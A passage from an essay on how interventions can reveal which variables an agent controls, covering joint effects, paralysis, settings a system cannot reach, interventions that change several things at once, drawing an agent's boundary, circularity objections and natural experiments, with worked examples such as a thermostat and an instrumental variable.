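Holding one switch still while flipping the other would also reveal the effect. An experimenter is most likely to miss it when both switches belong to the same agent and the experimenter overrides only one at a time, leaving the agent to set the other unpredictably. It is better to randomize all the candidates in the same trials and then check combinations of them. Even this has limits, because if ten switches controlled the light in this way, the settings of any nine would still carry no information about it.

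An intervention can also seem to have no effect when an experimenter checks its outcomes one at a time. Suppose a spy wants to send a yes or a no. The spy tosses a coin, counting heads as yes, and writes the result in one letter. In another letter, the spy writes whether that result differs from the message. Each letter by itself looks like a coin toss whatever the message is, but anyone with both letters can work out the message. An experimenter who changed the message and checked one letter at a time would conclude that it had no effect on either.

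*Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) offers a definition that has this problem. The paper places an observed variable $o^{(i)}$ in an agent's "sphere of influence" if setting one of the agent's action variables, $a^{(j)}$, changes how often $o^{(i)}$ takes each of its values some number of steps, h, later:

$$P\left(o^{(i)}_{t+h} \mid do(a^{(j)}_t = u)\right) \neq P\left(o^{(i)}_{t+h}\right)$$

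There is a causal path from the spy's message to the second letter, yet the condition fails. The condition is therefore not equivalent to a causal path from an action to the variable, although the paper treats it that way. Testing for it can establish influence but can't rule it out.

### When something blocks the system's output

A person with complete paralysis may decide to raise an arm, but the arm stays still. If the person had decided otherwise, nothing outside the body would have been different. The decision isn't a handle at the moment, but an experimenter would be wrong to conclude that there is no agent.

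In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) argue that a brain has no less capacity for agency when its body can't carry out what it intends. They compare this to a poker game that the best player loses because of bad cards but would probably have won with different ones.

The poker example also suggests a remedy: dealing more hands, which here means testing other ways the person might act. Someone who can't move an arm may still be able to move their eyes, or steer a cursor through electrodes in the brain. Adding electrodes gives the person a new handle, so the result doesn't show what they could do before, but it does show whether they could already make decisions and had no way to act on them.

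A test can also end too soon. In the ring of cells that LuValle and colleagues studied, a change spreads by at most one cell per step, so an experiment of 32 steps can't show whether a flip would eventually affect a cell 40 places away. When a flip doesn't have time to reach any of the cells of interest, the researchers score it as zero but report it as unreachable, so that nobody mistakes the zero for a sign of inactivity.

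Kagan and colleagues propose examining how a system processes information, since its behaviour alone can mislead. They divide systems into three classes, with I for the input, R for the output and ε for noise:

- *Class I* systems only scale or shift their input: R = αI + ε.
- *Class II* systems transform their input in a way that never changes, and may have a memory: R = T[I] + ε.
- *Class III* systems change the transformation T itself as a result of their own past activity.

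They regard Class III as necessary but not sufficient for agency. A paralysed person's brain would still belong to Class III, so requiring Class III avoids the false negative.

The classes are hard to apply, though. Kagan and colleagues put ordinary on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although both switch between on and off. Learning systems raise a deeper problem. A network that learns by adjusting its connections is in Class III if we treat the connections as part of its rule, but if we treat them as part of its memory, it is in Class II because the procedure for adjusting them never changes. We also can't tell from a system's class which variables it acts through.

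### Settings the system could never produce

A system sets its causal handles from its own internal state, so only the settings it can reach should count. A snail thrown at a window at 50 kilometres an hour may well break it, so the intervention do(speed = 50 km/h) has a large effect on the window, but no snail can reach that speed by itself. Ignoring this limit could also lead an experimenter to overestimate the thermostat in the heated room. Forcing the heater to 10, a setting the thermostat doesn't have, would double its apparent capacity.

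An experimenter can estimate which settings of a variable a system can produce by changing what the system senses or its internal state, then measuring how far the variable moves. This is better than counting only the settings in past records, which would exclude an emergency brake that a driver can pull but nobody has ever used. The experimenter still has to avoid interventions that push the variable further than the system could move it, as an electrode might by making a muscle contract harder than any decision could.

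*Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI* (Cohen, 2022) builds a causal model from what an agent can do. An action changes one state of the world into another, and a robot performs it by running one of its skills. The robot can combine these actions into sequences. In the main example, a robot arm can place, move and remove dominoes before pushing one over.

Cohen also considers imagined actions that the agent has no way to perform, such as removing the moon to see what would happen to the tides. Cohen leaves open which of these to allow but suggests that perhaps only physically possible ones are of interest. This limit seems sensible for predicting what would happen, but it is too loose for finding handles, because it would allow throwing a snail, which is physically possible.

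Some combinations of settings are physically impossible. Two dominoes can't occupy the same place, and the temperature, pressure and volume of a fixed amount of gas depend on each other, so nobody can heat a sealed gas while holding both its pressure and its volume constant. A method that tests a pair of variables while holding all the others fixed, like the one in *Discovering Agents*, can't be applied to such a system.

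### Probes that change several things at once

An extra hour of work has to come from somewhere. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2024), in *A phenomenological account for causality in terms of elementary actions*, divide a person's day into work, exercise, sleep and everything else, which must satisfy

$$W + E + S + O = 24$$

No intervention can change hours of work alone, so "the effect of work on health" has no definite meaning. Losing an hour of sleep would probably affect health differently from losing an hour of exercise. The experimenter has to describe the whole action, such as replacing an hour of sleep with an hour of work.

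Averages cause a similar problem. Suppose a rival copies a firm's price in the north, while the firm copies the rival's price in the south. If the firm raises its average price by charging more in the north, the rival's average rises too, but it stays the same if the firm charges more in the south instead. Janzing and Garrido Mejia use an abstract model with this structure to show that even the direction of causation between two averages can depend on which components someone changes. In this example, the solution is to analyze each region's prices separately.

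An experimenter who knows what else a probe changes can sometimes separate the effects. For example, an experimenter might push a robot to find out how moving its arm affects the furniture. One push moves the arm by 1 unit and the body by 1 unit, and the furniture moves by 5. Another moves the arm by 1 and the body by 2, and the furniture moves by 7. If the effects add up, each unit of body movement contributes 2 and each unit of arm movement contributes 3. A third push would help check whether they do.

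If the side effects are unknown, a sham probe may help. The experimenter goes through the whole procedure without changing the variable, as when a doctor gives a patient an inactive pill, and compares the result with that of the real intervention. LuValle and colleagues ran sham flips on their ring of cells and found no effect in any of them.

Cohen points out that interventions on independent parts of a system have the same result in either order, whereas a later intervention on the same variable overwrites an earlier one. If the order matters for two interventions that were supposed to be separate, at least one of them probably changes something it shouldn't. Getting the same result in both orders is weaker evidence that they are separate, because the effects of two imprecise interventions could also add up to the same total either way.

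Experimenters can also add variation to a variable while leaving the system's own control of it in place. The Encyclopedia's example is an experiment that gives people random amounts of money on top of their usual income. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) contrasts such *soft* interventions, which leave a variable's usual causes in place, with *perfect* ones, which cut them off. Soft interventions can be possible where perfect ones are not, but a controller can cancel them. If somebody brings a small stove into the room, the thermostat will turn its heater down, and the total heating may not change.

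### Probes that the system responds to

A dog's owner wants to know whether the dog would steal a sausage, so the owner puts one on a low table and stands beside it. The dog doesn't take it. The owner learns little from this about what the dog would do when alone, because the owner's presence is part of what the dog responds to. Setting up a camera and leaving the room would be a better test.

This is in tension with the tests for use. In the experiments with the mouse on ice, the mouse had to find out about the change to adapt to it. The experimenter wants to keep the system from treating the change as a test and behaving differently because of that. Experimenters can sometimes do this by making the kinds of changes that also happen naturally, making them at unpredictable times, and mixing them with sham probes.

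*Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) considers a related problem with AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks. An early intervention can change what the agent does and encounters next, which affects both the final outcome and later opportunities to intervene. For instance, if someone stops an agent from deleting a file, it may abandon that approach and never reach the next decision the researcher had planned to test.

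The paper's design specifies in advance when an intervention is allowed, assigns interventions at random, and records the whole history of the interaction along with the outcome. It needs no access to the agent's internal state. The design can show the total effect of intervening, including effects that come through the agent's response. But someone looking for causal handles also wants to know what the action would have done if the agent hadn't responded. That requires measuring the effect before the agent can react, or fixing its later actions too.

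### Can an experiment find the boundary?

The tests so far assume that we know roughly where the system ends. LuValle and colleagues found that widening the region they called the agent could reverse their result. They calculated a directional score from the outward effect, X, and the inward effect, Y:

$$\alpha = \frac{X - Y}{X + Y}$$

In one series of simulations, the agent's cells followed one update rule (number 45) and 200 surrounding cells followed another (number 2).

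| Width of the agent | Directional score | Outward effect for each unit of inward effect |
|---|---|---|
| 6 cells | −0.438 | 0.39 |
| 10 cells | −0.238 | 0.62 |
| 20 cells | +0.115 | 1.26 |

Widening the agent also changed the physical system, because the extra cells followed the agent's rule, as LuValle and colleagues make clear. The result therefore doesn't show that an observer can turn a passive system into an active one by redrawing the line around the agent. A proper test would keep the same ring and rules and move only the line, and they haven't run one.

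They suggest scoring such a test by choosing several reasonable boundaries and measuring the system's effects with each. The score would be 1 minus the average distance between these results and a reference result, so a score near 1 would mean that the choice of boundary hardly affects the results. A high score wouldn't be enough to identify an agent, since a rock that responds to nothing would get the same result with every boundary.

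Abel and colleagues argue that even whether something counts as an agent depends on four choices, which they call a *reference frame*: a boundary, a set of causal variables, a standard for having a goal, and a standard for adapting. To illustrate the choice of boundary, they borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. We might count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on the activity.

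Kagan and colleagues object that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. That doesn't follow, because a property can depend on a choice of reference and still be objective. A passenger's speed, for example, depends on whether we measure it relative to the train or the ground, but there is a correct answer for each. Their own distinction between Class II and Class III also depends on such a choice, as the learning network showed.

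*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that each agent has its own way of dividing variables into those inside its model and those outside, and that other agents are part of its environment. This is a reason to expect more than one correct frame. In chess, each player is part of the other's environment, so their two descriptions put the boundary in different places without contradicting each other.

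Interventions can rule out some choices of boundary between an agent and its environment. If an experimenter has included an outside clock in the agent, changing the rest of the agent's internal state will leave the clock unaffected, which shows that the agent doesn't set it. If the experimenter has left out an arm, changing the internal state will move the arm. But the experimenter needs a provisional boundary before starting, because without one there is no "internal state" to change.

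The stick is more difficult because changing the signals from the person's brain moves both the hand and the stick, so we can't use this experiment to tell which of them belongs to the person. A fencing referee might treat the tip of the sword as part of the fencer, while a doctor would stop at the hand, though both could agree on every experimental result. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but mention choosing the one most useful for prediction or explanation, which seems about right for the stick.

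### The charge of circularity

Menzies and Price's theory defines causes by what a free agent could bring about, which raises a more basic objection. If the concept of a cause depends on the concept of an agent, using causes to find agents looks circular.

Woodward replies by defining interventions without reference to agents. Something counts as an intervention because of its place in the causal structure, so a branch that falls into a stream and jams a waterwheel can qualify, as can a hand that stops the wheel. His conditions still refer to causes, but not to the causal link being tested.

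Critics reply that this doesn't solve the problem, because to know that something is an intervention on X, we have to know that it causes X, which is a claim about a further possible intervention, and so on without end. In *How agency can solve interventionism's problem of circularity*, Gijsbers and de Bruin (2014) distinguish two versions of this objection. De Regt and Glymour hold that a definition of this kind can't give the meaning of "cause". Baumgartner objects that nobody could ever start testing causal claims, because every test would need an earlier one.

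Gijsbers and de Bruin aren't persuaded by the complaint about meaning. Suppose we define a law as a rule that a legislature has made, and a legislature as a body that the law has authorised to make rules. These definitions might fully explain both words even though they couldn't help anyone identify the first law. Gijsbers and de Bruin take Baumgartner's complaint more seriously. They answer that people begin with a simpler idea of causation, which comes from acting and seeing what happens and can be applied without earlier causal knowledge. People later extend this idea to causes that nobody can control, and most of what they had already learned remains true. Gijsbers and de Bruin argue that research on how children learn about causes fits this account.

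Menzies and Price had given a similar answer. A child can learn what "looks red" means from red samples, and can learn what bringing something about means by doing so. Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, defends this as an account of how people acquire the concept. He accepts that it would fail as an account of what causation is made of, because acting is already a form of causing. He now prefers to ask why creatures like us came to talk about causes. An answer can use causal language, as long as it doesn't require the people whose talk it explains to have had that language already.

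None of this makes the search for agents circular, because we have to assume only the investigator's agency. A biologist who tests a bacterium has to be able to act, but doesn't have to know beforehand whether the bacterium is an agent.

Janzing and Garrido Mejia take another route. They worry that we can't say which actions are interventions on X without already having a causal model, so they start from a list of *elementary actions* that somebody outside the system can perform. X causes Y, relative to that list, if it contains only two kinds of action:

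- actions that change P(X) and leave P(Y | X) as it was
- actions that leave P(X) as it was and change P(Y | X)

They illustrate the idea with an urn of red and blue balls. The player can swap a ball for one of the other color, or add or remove a red ball. A swap changes the number of blue balls, which determines the number of red balls because the total stays the same. Adding or removing a red ball changes only the number of red balls. On this definition, the number of blue balls causes the number of red balls. If the player could add and remove blue balls instead of red ones, the direction would reverse.

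The causal direction can also change with circumstances. When rabbits have plenty of food, adding a rabbit raises the total they eat but not the amount each one eats, so Janzing and Garrido Mejia say that consumption per rabbit causes total consumption. When food is short, adding a rabbit lowers the amount each one eats and leaves the total unchanged, so the total is now the cause.

It may seem strange to say that one count of balls causes another. The proposal is most useful for abstract quantities such as a company's revenue, which have no wires or moving parts to trace. For a robot's arm, we can usually examine the hardware to find out which part a change affects, and Janzing and Garrido Mejia accept that this works for many technical devices.

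Their definition avoids one circularity, since it doesn't need a causal model to decide what counts as an intervention. But it assumes there are actors outside the system whose actions the system doesn't influence, and it requires a judgement about which actions are elementary. They admit that this judgement is debatable in some of their examples. Two investigators with different tools could therefore list different elementary actions and disagree about whether a company's revenue is one of its handles, and both could be right relative to their own lists.

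### Systems that nobody can probe

Some experiments would be wrong even if they were cheap and easy, such as injuring a patient to see what the patient's decisions normally do, or starting a war to study how governments respond. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has criticised Woodward's approach for tying causation to one kind of test, which would imply that systems we can't test that way have no causes. The Encyclopedia answers that causal claims concern what would happen under an intervention, whether or not anybody can perform it. We can't move the moon, but we can use the theory of gravity to predict what would happen to the tides if we did. There is no equally reliable theory of companies or wild animals.

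The alternative is to look for a *natural experiment*, an event that changes the variable in the way an experimenter would have done. Nobody has to plan it. Returning to the heated room, suppose the thermostat senses only the heat loss and sets the heater to match, but nobody has recorded the heat loss. On some days, chosen in effect at random, a dip in the electricity supply makes the heater deliver 1 degree less than it should:

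| | Average heating | Average room temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Days without a dip | 4 | 20 |
| Days with a dip | 3 | 19 |

The dip is an example of an *instrumental variable*, something that changes the candidate action variable and affects the outcome in no other way. Dividing one difference by the other gives the heater's effect:

$$\frac{19 - 20}{3 - 4} = 1$$

Each degree of heating warms the room by one degree, which is correct, and we didn't need to know the heat loss to find this. We could not have used the earlier method of comparing days with the same heat loss here.

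This depends on the dip being linked to the room's temperature only through the heater. Suppose the dips come from storms that also blow cold air down the chimney, which cools the room by another degree without the thermostat sensing it. The temperature on those days would fall to 18, and the heater would seem twice as powerful as it is. The investigator couldn't detect the mistake from the three recorded variables alone and would need to know that storms can also cool the room through the chimney.

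Rules with a sharp cut-off can also help. Suppose a council gives a licence to every restaurant that scores at least 80 in an inspection. Restaurants that score 79 and 80 are probably very similar, so a large difference in their later income would suggest that the council's decision affects income. Economists call this method a *regression discontinuity*. It fails if owners can push their scores just over the cut-off, and it provides little evidence about the decision's effect on restaurants that score 40.

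Natural experiments can test where something comes from and what it is used for, as well as what it affects. If a trading firm's computers crash and a certain stream of orders stops while other trading continues, the orders probably came from that firm. If a landslide closes a road and drivers take another route to the same town, they were probably using the road to get there.

The main drawback is that investigators cannot choose which events occur. A landslide may close the wrong road, or close the right one only once, and solving the backup and joint-effect problems requires particular combinations of changes that may never occur. When a few deliberate experiments are possible, it makes sense to save them for questions that existing records leave open. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* describes methods for choosing experiments on a fixed budget, and notes that a new intervention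 can distinguish between causal structures that fit the existing data about equally well.
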